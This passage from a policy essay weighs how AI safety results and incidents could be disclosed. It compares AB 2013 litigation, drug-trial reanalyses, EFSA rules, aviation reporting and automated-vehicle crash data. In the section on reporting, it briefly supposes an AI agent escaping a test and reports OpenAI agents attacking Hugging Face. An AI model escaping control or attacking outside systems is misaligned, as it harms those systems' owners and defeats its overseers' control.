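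AI companies could reply that their position differs from Monsanto's. The federal government had regulated pesticides since 1910, and Monsanto received a valuable registration in exchange for its data. Advanced AI has a much shorter regulatory history. The courts are now considering how far *Monsanto* applies beyond industries like pesticides.

### Drug prices and compelled speech

Companies also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make anyone speak. The main recent ruling concerns an Oregon law that makes drug companies report prices, costs and the reasons for large price increases to a state agency, which publishes the information. The agency withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. It has received thousands of claimed trade secrets and had never published one when the case was decided.

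In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the law. The drug companies had argued that publishing a trade secret would always be a taking. The court disagreed, because the damage would depend on the secret and on how much of it the agency released. A company could still bring a claim over a particular disclosure.

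On speech, the Ninth Circuit distinguished between facts about a product and opinions on fraught political questions. It had earlier ruled against a law that made social media companies explain what they considered hate speech or extremism. The majority held that a company reporting why it raised a price is stating a historical fact about its own decision. One judge partly dissented, arguing that the pricing law made companies give opinions.

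A similar distinction would probably help a law on AI safety results, because a score is a fact, and so is the number of times a safeguard failed. On the majority's reasoning, a state might even be able to ask which factors a company considered before it released a model. A requirement to say whether a risk is "acceptable" would be easier to challenge, because the answer is closer to an opinion.

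The Ninth Circuit also favoured having the state publish the information itself, because a company then doesn't have to give its customers a message it disagrees with. An AI law would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if companies filed their results with an agency and the agency posted them. SB 53 instead makes companies publish on their own websites.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

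California's law on training data, AB 2013, also requires companies to publish information on their websites. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI released since 2022 and available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must address at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether the company bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information and how the company cleaned them. Companies may give the number of data points as a range. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, notes that the law does not specify how detailed a summary must be. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

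xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a short disclosure the next day, which it said revealed no secrets. It argued that a fuller one would take its property, compel it to speak and leave it guessing what the law required. In its request to block the law, it complained that the disclosures would give competitors "a roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

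Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had mostly described AI companies in general. It hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or much larger than its competitors', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. Three weeks later, in a brief to the Supreme Court in the Oregon case, xAI (2026) did describe its datasets as "unique" and said it had spent substantial resources on developing and safeguarding them.

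xAI's rivals have made its argument harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures under the law. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* suggests, xAI now has to explain why it can't do the same. This is a fair point, though the rivals' summaries may be too general to test the question, and xAI could have methods that they lack.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly, which would normally trigger strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. But because people can use the summaries to choose between AI products, Bernal thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, and he applied a more lenient test. xAI claimed that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, which he rejected as implausible. He still found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the speech claim, because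 the evidence didn't yet show whether the law demands more than it needs to. He thought it was too early to call the law vague, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" freely in its own complaint.

xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent rulings that had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The appeal is only about whether to block the law while the case continues, so a defeat for xAI wouldn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

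The Supreme Court may change the rules first, because the drug companies have asked it to hear the Oregon case. One of their questions, listed in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. In June the justices asked for the federal government's view, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. A win for the drug companies could weaken both AB 2013 and any law that forces AI companies to publish safety results.

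A law requiring companies to publish safety results should be easier to defend than one requiring them to disclose training data. A list of data sources might help a rival assemble a similar dataset, but a rival couldn't use a failure rate to work out how to build the model. AB 2013 also covers models that companies released before the law existed, when they couldn't take the duty to publish into account. A safety law limited to future models would avoid that problem. A company that challenged it would have to identify the particular secret that publication would reveal, which xAI has not yet done in court.

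## What full files showed that summaries hid: medicines, pesticides and chemicals

American courts have so far left governments considerable room to publish companies' safety data. How much the public would gain depends on whether people who read a full file reach different conclusions from people who read the summary. Outsiders can't check this for AI models because the full model reports are still secret. Medicine offers the best substitute comparison. Drug companies send regulators a long report on each trial, doctors mostly read a short journal article, and researchers have compared the two many times.

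### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

To sell a new antidepressant in the United States, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works better than a placebo. The company registers each trial with the FDA in advance and names the primary outcome, the result that will decide whether the trial succeeded. Afterwards it submits the data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. This makes it hard to switch to a more flattering outcome once the results are in, a safeguard that journal articles lacked.

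*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, with the published articles. The FDA's reviews of the eight older drugs came from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests, and the reviews of the other four were on the FDA's website.

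| FDA's verdict | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as a success | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | (same 37) | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) were successful. The FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%). Eleven articles contradicted the FDA. The trials they described had shown no significant benefit on the primary outcome, but two of the articles gave that result less prominence than a better one, and nine left it out.

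Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked in print. They used an effect size, *g*, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). Many reports didn't give the averages consistently, so they worked backwards from each trial's p-value. They converted it into a *t* statistic and combined that with the number of patients in each group:

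*g* = *t* × √(1/*n*(drug) + 1/*n*(placebo))

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the drugs looked about a third more effective in print than they were. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

All 12 drugs still beat the placebo on the FDA's data, but by a smaller margin. That reduction could matter to a patient who has to put up with side effects. The count of missing trials is probably a little high, because Turner and colleagues ignored articles that covered several trials at once. They also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the results or journals had turned them down.

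They found all this in the FDA's reviews, without the companies' full reports. If the AI Office published its assessments of model reports, outsiders might be able to check the public summaries in a similar way.

The problem later shrank. In a follow-up paper, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, companies published seven accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. By then, medical journals had begun requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had required companies to report results. Those rules probably helped, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have helped too.

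### Tamiflu's 1,300-page reports

Governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in case of a pandemic. An influential 2003 analysis of ten company trials reported that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions, but most of those trials had never been published in full. Researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, campaigned with the medical journal BMJ for four years to get the complete reports. They had them by late 2013, according to MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*. The Tamiflu reports averaged about 1,300 pages.

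Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, worked from 107 such reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, zanamivir. They judged 46 trials good enough for formal analysis, including 20 of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants. In adults with flu symptoms who took Tamiflu, the symptoms first eased after 6.3 days instead of 7. The drug had no significant effect on hospital admissions. One extra patient had nausea for every 28 who took it, and one extra vomited for every 22. When people took it as a precaution, it prevented symptoms in one person out of every 33.

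The reports didn't settle whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia. It seemed to prevent about one case for every 100 adults treated, but nobody had verified those cases. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant, and no trial had defined pneumonia. More access can't fix a measurement that the company never made properly. An AI company's full report would have the same limit if its tests for deception, for example, were too crude to detect it.

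Experts continued to argue about Tamiflu (oseltamivir). *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recommends that governments keep stockpiles, because observational studies consistently suggest that the drug reduces deaths among severely ill patients. Such studies are weaker evidence than randomised trials, since the patients who got the drug may have differed from those who didn't. Later work has supported the Cochrane reviewers, at least on hospital admissions. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* included about 3,400 more patients than earlier analyses and found little or no effect on admissions, although the industry-sponsored trials alone did suggest a benefit.

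### Study 329, from the article down to the patient's form

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with depression. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran it in the 1990s with 275 patients, some of whom took a placebo or the older drug imipramine. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) went back to the company's documents and concluded that the drug was neither safe nor effective for adolescents.

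Le Noury and colleagues agreed with the company's figures on whether the drug worked. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance and was well short of the 4 points that the trial plan treated as meaningful. The 2001 article reached a better result by reporting four outcomes that weren't in the trial plan. In its report, the company dated these outcomes to an analysis plan written before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that analysis plan and never got it. A reader who had only the article and the original trial plan could have seen that the outcomes had changed.

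Side effects required much more digging. The table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-harming episodes according to each source.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article of 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's full report, as the company counted | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Same report, as Le Noury and colleagues counted | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The article and the company's report mostly called these episodes "emotional lability", a phrase that few readers would connect with suicide. Le Noury and colleagues went back to the trial doctors' original wording in the report's appendices. They also included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. The numbers are small, and other people could classify some cases differently, but the company's file supported a more worrying count than its tables did.

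GSK also let the researchers see the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient, about 77,000 pages. The researchers had to read them through a remote computer system so awkward that only one person could do the work in practice, and they got through the forms of 93 patients. Among the 31 who had taken paroxetine, they found 23 side effects that the company's listings had missed, about half of them psychiatric. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

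Le Noury and colleagues admit that they might look biased, since doubts about the article had brought some of them together. To guard against this, they classified the side effects without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and made their data available to others. GSK has denied that the article was false or misleading.

British officials advised against paroxetine for depressed under-18s in 2003, and the FDA put a warning about suicidal behaviour on all antidepressants in 2004, more than ten years before the reanalysis. The case therefore also shows what a regulator with confidential access can do. Other researchers still kept citing the misleading article. GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the drug for adolescents, but the journal didn't attach a warning to the article until September 2025, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Controversial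 Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the critic's lawsuit against the publisher, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides*.

### Do full reports usually look worse?

These cases are famous partly because somebody already suspected a problem, so they can't show how often a full file contradicts its summary. But they aren't isolated. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of selective reporting in research on treatments for 40 conditions.

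A German institute that assesses medicines checked whether the documents on 268 trials, drawn from 16 of its drug assessments, gave complete information on 12 basic items such as the primary outcome and side effects. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that the companies' full reports did so 90% of the time, entries in public trial registers 51%, and journal articles 46%. Someone reading only the articles would often have been unable to judge a trial's quality.

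That uncertainty can hurt a company that did its work well. In trials of the painkiller diclofenac, the full reports averaged 181 pages and the articles 13. According to *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea*, reviewers who saw only the articles marked the trials down for missing details, but the full reports showed that the researchers had run them properly. An AI company that tests carefully but publishes a thin summary may be losing credit in the same way.

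### What the European Medicines Agency publishes

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU, now publishes much of what the Cochrane reviewers had to campaign for. Under its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it posts the company's overview and summary of the evidence, along with the full report on each trial. According to the EMA's *Clinical data publication*, it also posts appendices containing the trial's plan, a sample of the form used to record patients' data, and the statistical methods. Anyone who registers can read these documents.

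These documents include the plan, so a reader could catch a switched outcome like the one in Study 329. Recounting the suicidal episodes would be much harder, because the three appendices don't include the listings of individual patients' side effects.

The company proposes redactions to the EMA. It must hide details that could identify patients, and it can ask to hide commercial secrets if it justifies each redaction. The EMA presumes that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. It reviews the proposal and recommends changes, and the company then submits a revised version for publication. Redactions that protect the company are black and those that protect patients are blue, each with its own label, so readers can tell why text was removed. Measure 10.2 of the AI code doesn't require companies to mark their redactions at all.

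Publication began in October 2016, and in its first year the European Medicines Agency (EMA) posted files on 50 medicines. The agency, which had to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, suspended the policy in December 2018 to free staff for other work. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines in 2020 and resumed publication for medicines with new active ingredients in September 2023. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) set out the next step, which was to cover nearly all new applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, but not generic copies. That wider scope has applied since April 2025, according to Kirkegaard (2025). The pause left a backlog of more than 1,800 procedures, by the EMA's count.

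The EMA could suspend publication because it had adopted the policy itself, and no law required it to continue. The AI Office is much smaller and could face the same problem, though it would have far fewer files to process.

### PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health

People can also request documents from the EMA under the EU's access law, and two companies went to court to stop it from releasing their reports. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a report on a trial of Translarna, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health wanted to withhold toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The EMA had already blacked out some passages, but the companies argued that a general presumption of non-disclosure should cover the entire reports, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on both cases on 22 January 2020.

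The court sided with the EMA. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the court held that the agency did not have to presume the documents were confidential and could examine them individually. A company that objects must explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it. Bore (2020) notes in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* that the court rejected the advice of its Advocate General, whose opinion had surprised many observers.

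The companies lost because an institution may choose whether to use a presumption, so they had no right to demand one. It is less clear when an institution may use one against the public. A legal commentary, *We Can Only Presume* (2021), describes the relationship between presumptions and commercial interests as "shrouded in mist". For AI, the rulings mean that a company probably couldn't force the AI Office to treat a whole model report as secret, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the Office from doing so on its own initiative, as the Commission did with X's risk report.

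### The glyphosate rulings

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. They differed partly because the cancer agency used only public evidence, while EFSA also relied on unpublished company studies. Outsiders couldn't judge whether those studies justified EFSA's conclusion.

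Anthony Tweedale, a chemicals campaigner, asked for two toxicity studies that officials used to set the safe daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament asked for the methods and results of unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests, mainly to protect the companies' commercial interests.

On 7 March 2019 the General Court annulled both refusals. It relied on the rule that commercial interests can't block the release of information on emissions into the environment. EFSA had argued that the studies were about a substance's dangers, not its emissions. The court replied that farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so its release into the environment is certain, and that the public has a right to know the effects of emissions as well as their quantity.

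This reasoning is unlikely to open up AI model reports, because a model's test results have nothing to do with emissions. The case is also weak evidence that secret files overturn official conclusions, since the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023 for another ten years after a new assessment under more open rules.

### Publishing pesticide studies by default

More than a million people signed a petition against glyphosate that also complained about secret industry studies. The EU responded with Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021 to pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products that EFSA assesses. EFSA must now publish the studies behind an application early in its assessment, even if nobody requests them.

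A company can keep something secret only if it is on a list and the company shows that publication could cause it significant harm. The general list has four entries:

- the manufacturing process, except for information relevant to safety;
- commercial links between the applicant and producers or importers;
- where the company buys its materials, its market share and its business strategy;
- the exact composition of the product, except for information relevant to safety.

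Pesticide law adds a few more items to the list of what can be kept confidential, such as certain impurities and the names of people who carry out animal tests. The list doesn't include bad results. In an emergency, EFSA can disclose even the listed items if that is needed to protect health or the environment.

The company sends in a full version and a redacted one. EFSA posts the redacted version while it examines each confidentiality claim, so the public can read most of the file without waiting for a decision. If EFSA plans to reject a claim, it tells the company, which has two weeks to object or withdraw its application. EFSA normally decides within ten weeks of receiving the claim, and publishes any passages it has ruled can't stay secret.

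The regulation also addresses studies that a company might want to leave out. The company and the laboratory must each register a study in an EFSA database before it begins. EFSA treats an application as invalid if it omits a registered study or includes an unregistered one, unless the company has a good explanation. Officials can therefore notice the kind of gap that Turner and colleagues found in the journals.

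### Health and safety studies on chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets companies claim confidentiality for much of what they tell the EPA about industrial chemicals. That protection generally doesn't cover health and safety studies on chemicals that are on the market or subject to the act's testing or notification rules. The act defines a health and safety study as any study of a chemical's effects on health or the environment, including the underlying data.

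The EPA must still withhold parts of a study that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and the claims usually expire after ten years unless the company renews them. A doctor treating a poisoned patient can also get confidential details.

Companies have often claimed a chemical's name as confidential, so the public may get a toxicity study without knowing which substance it covers. Similarly, a test result published under an AI law would be of little use if the company didn't say exactly which version of a model it had tested and with which safeguards.

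### What AI regulators could borrow

A closed list of what companies may keep secret would suit AI well. A company would have to fit each redaction under a listed heading, such as architecture or training methods, rather than simply call it "sensitive commercial information". EFSA's safety exceptions to confidentiality are also worth copying, because they would cover facts such as whether people can read the model's reasoning.

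The list would also need an entry for details that could help attackers, which are a much smaller worry with pesticide studies. Companies could overuse a security exception, and outsiders would struggle to challenge the removal of text they can't read. That is a strong reason to let an authority decide what to withhold, as the EMA and EFSA do.

Companies could also register important tests before running them. An entry might give the model version, the date, the number of tasks and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards. If a summary later reported a different measure, or no result at all, readers would know to ask why. AI developers test their models constantly while building them, so the register would fill up with trivial entries unless the duty were limited to the tests that a company uses to justify a release.

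### What AI lacks

The rules for medicines and pesticides work largely because a company needs permission to sell. EFSA can reject an incomplete application, and a company that objects to publication still has to apply. An AI developer in the EU can release a model without the AI Office's approval, so the Office can't delay every launch until the documents are complete.

Drug trials also have a common format. Companies everywhere arrange their applications under the same international headings, and each trial has a plan and a primary outcome. The Cochrane reviewers could therefore combine trials, and Turner and colleagues could check whether an article reported a different primary outcome from the one planned. AI companies choose their own tests, thresholds and scoring methods, so a researcher with ten full model reports might learn a lot about each company and still be unable to rank them.

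Publication also does less commercial harm to a drug or pesticide company than it would to an AI company. Patents protect a new medicine even when its details are public, and EU law stops makers of generic copies from relying on the original company's trial data for eight years after approval. Regulation 2019/1381 leaves such protection in place after EFSA publishes a study, and Congress similarly restricted rivals' use of the data at issue in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Restrictions like these wouldn't protect a published AI training method, because a rival could use it without a regulator's approval, and its owner might never find out.

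The reanalysis of Study 329 came fourteen years after the original article, when doctors were still prescribing paroxetine. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so readers would also have to work much faster to help the people using it. Medical researchers can't repeat a trial on 275 teenagers just to check it, but if an AI company publishes its test methods in enough detail and the model is on sale, an outsider can rerun many of the harmless tests within days.

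## Whether publicity makes companies report less

Outsiders can rerun a published test, but they can't learn about an accident that way. If an AI agent escapes from a test and does no damage, the AI Office and the public will hear about it only if someone at the company reports it. Supporters of confidential reporting expect more reports, and franker ones, when the public can't read them. The Commission made a similar argument when it refused to release X's risk report. The best support for the claim that confidentiality improves reporting comes from aviation.

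### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but airlines had no system for sharing such warnings (NASA, 2021).

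The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to confess to an agency that could fine them and suspend their licences, so since April 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can report too.

NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots, read each report and may phone the sender for details. They then remove the names of people and companies and any other identifying information. NASA publishes many of the anonymous accounts in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, and sends alerts about urgent hazards. NASA says it has never exposed a sender's identity.

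The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme doesn't cover. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it against the pilot. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days and has no other recorded violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, as the law firm Shackelford explains in *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*.

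The programme received more than 106,000 reports in 2023. According to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*, it now generally receives over 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. Reporters clearly trust it, but the numbers don't show how much of that trust is due to confidentiality. A pilot who files also gets some protection against suspension, and might file for that reason alone.

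It is also hard to say how many lives the reports have saved. Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so a rise in reports of one hazard may only mean that pilots have started to notice it. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but the FAA also began requiring ground-proximity alarms in airliners around then, and aircraft and training have improved since. The clearest evidence is still the crash that led to the programme, because a warning from the United crew could have reached the TWA pilots in time.

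### Airlines that report themselves

Companies can get similar leniency. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) covers airlines, aircraft manufacturers and other firms that disclose their own apparent violations. The FAA normally forgoes a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the company reported it before the FAA found out. The company must also stop the violation at once and make a lasting fix, which the FAA checks.

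Under a 1996 law, the FAA must withhold safety information that people or companies give it voluntarily if it finds that disclosure would discourage such reports, that the reports help it do its job, and that withholding the information is consistent with its safety duties. Officials have to predict how disclosure would affect reporting, but the law doesn't require them to test the prediction.

Much less stays secret after an aircraft crashes. The airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The NTSB publishes a report that names the airline and gives the probable cause, and it releases much of the evidence. But it doesn't release cockpit sound recordings, though it may publish a transcript, and people suing for damages can't use its report as evidence. Pilots still send NASA thousands of reports a month, so publishing accident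 investigations evidently hasn't deterred them.

### Early-warning data on cars

After a series of deadly Firestone tyre failures, Congress passed a law in 2000 that made vehicle and tyre manufacturers report early signs of defects. Larger manufacturers tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) every quarter how many claims they have received about deaths, injuries and property damage. They also report the number of consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are accounts of problems from dealers and the company's own staff.

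The public can see the data on deaths, injuries and property damage. NHTSA keeps the complaints, warranty claims and field reports confidential on the grounds, stated in its regulation, that publishing them would help competitors and make such information harder for the agency to obtain in future. Publication could have this second effect even though the reports are compulsory, because a company can only hand over what it has recorded, and it might ask its dealers for less detail if the records became public.

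These data are of limited use for automated driving. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA explains that a company must report a death only if somebody has blamed a defect, and that the reports don't identify which vehicles have automated systems. The reports also arrive too late for investigators to examine many crashes while the evidence is fresh.

### The order on automated-vehicle crashes

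NHTSA therefore issued a separate order in 2021, which now names 106 companies. It covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises, and automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a serious crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

At the end of 2024, one of President-elect Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping the programme, according to a Reuters story cited in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. NHTSA kept it but relaxed several duties from June 2025.

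| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update the next month if there is important news |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle only needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated vehicle | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
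| Month without crashes | Report confirming this | No report |

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. Companies no longer have to send monthly confirmations, so one that has stopped reporting now looks the same as one with no crashes.

In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA kept the amended order unchanged and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, and rejected independent verification because it would delay the reports.

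NHTSA publishes the data every month. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company can claim confidentiality for only three items on the form:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for;
- the narrative, a written account of the crash.

The company must mark the exact words in the narrative that it wants kept confidential and send NHTSA its reasons. For everything else, NHTSA tells companies in advance that it will publish the information and gives them no assurance of secrecy. It cites the *Argus Leader* ruling, in which the Supreme Court left open whether information can count as confidential without such an assurance. Other agencies, including any that collect AI incident reports, could copy this approach. A company that doesn't report on time, fully and truthfully can face penalties of up to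 $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What Tesla hides and its rivals publish

Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, and has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. These figures come from *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by Electrek, a news site sharply critical of Tesla's secrecy. Tesla argues that disclosure would harm it financially, and in its March 2026 *Request for Confidential Treatment* it asked NHTSA to protect further data on eight crashes under Exemption 4, which covers commercial information.

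Several large competitors publish their narratives, so an account of a crash evidently doesn't have to reveal a trade secret. In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of all 17 of its robotaxi crash reports, this time with the narratives visible, Electrek reported. In at least two of the crashes, a remote operator had been driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator had driven the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. These details are useful to anyone judging whether the cars can drive themselves, and it is hard to see what a rival could copy from them.

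Tesla hides the most information and also reports the most crashes. Its reports have kept rising, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026, including four fatal ones. But confidentiality may not be why Tesla reports more. Electrek believes that Tesla drivers use driver-assistance systems for more miles than other companies' drivers do, though the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Tesla also collects a lot of data from its cars, so it learns about crashes that other companies may miss.

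A company has to report only the crashes it has heard about, and Ford's experience suggests that this limit matters a great deal. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when NTSB investigators called. It was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the process to report crashes. Promising Ford more secrecy would not have produced an earlier report, because Ford didn't know about the crashes.

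OpenAI likewise learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Companies required to report incidents also need to be required to look for them. Otherwise, those that monitor carefully will have the worst records.

Letting companies report confidentially doesn't guarantee honest reports either. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA, although it could have asked the agency to keep the narrative confidential. It later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

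Publicity can also expose missing reports. Electrek compares the unredacted fields in the federal crash data, such as the city, month and time, with local news stories. By mid-October it had matched nine fatal crashes that police or journalists had described without mentioning driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added to the count in November. Electrek also noticed that a crash in New Jersey was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next release. The matches show that Tesla's software was on shortly before the crashes, but don't prove that it caused them.

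Publication makes an honest report more damaging to a company, because customers may read it, but it also makes silence riskier, because outsiders can notice that an incident is missing. The second effect is probably strong for fatal car crashes, which leave police records and news stories. It is weaker for AI incidents that leave traces only on a company's own computers.

### Section 6(b) and the complaints database

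American law gives makers of consumer goods unusual control over what their regulator publishes. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) normally has to warn a company at least 15 days before it releases information that identifies the company's product. The company can comment, and the CPSC must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and the release is fair. If the company still objects, the CPSC must give it further notice, and the company can sue to block the release. The CPSC can shorten these periods if public health and safety require it.

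Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the threat of a long and expensive lawsuit gives companies something close to a veto. The group says the CPSC usually avoids the problem by issuing vague warnings that don't name a product.

The law protects companies' own hazard reports even more strongly. A company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of getting information suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC generally can't publish that report unless the company agrees, a recall or similar remedy is in place, the CPSC has brought a case, or it formally finds that public safety requires disclosure.

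Since 2011 the public has also had access to a complaints database, SaferProducts.gov. Consumers, doctors and public officials can report injuries or risks there, and section 6(b) doesn't apply to their reports. The CPSC sends each report to the manufacturer and normally publishes it ten business days later, with any reply the company wants published. The company can ask the CPSC to correct material errors or remove confidential information.

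The database doesn't include the hazard reports that companies file themselves. It also depends on people realising that a product may be to blame, which is hard for a parent whose baby has died in its sleep and who doesn't know of similar deaths.

### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play, a reclining infant seat marketed for sleep, in October 2009, according to a later investigation by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2021). In May 2018 the CPSC warned parents about deaths in "inclined sleep products". The Consumer Federation of America (2023) points out that the alert didn't identify specific products in a way that would help most caregivers.

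A Consumer Reports journalist had meanwhile requested data from the CPSC, and officials sent it without removing the manufacturers' names, as they should have done. CPSC's *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure* says the agency discovered on 1 April 2019 that it had been releasing such information without following the required procedures. Since 2017 the agency had sent data on more than 11,000 firms to 29 recipients, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Does the CPSC Protect?*, and it now asked them to return or destroy the data.

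Consumer Reports had found fatal incidents linked to the Rock 'n Play in the data. It told the CPSC, and an official asked it not to publish the story, as it recounts in *CR statement regarding CPSC information disclosure*. Events then moved quickly:

- On 5 April the CPSC (2019) and Fisher-Price jointly warned parents about the Rock 'n Play, citing ten deaths of infants who had rolled over in it.
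- On 8 April Consumer Reports linked the product to at least 32 deaths. Its count wasn't limited to babies who had rolled over.
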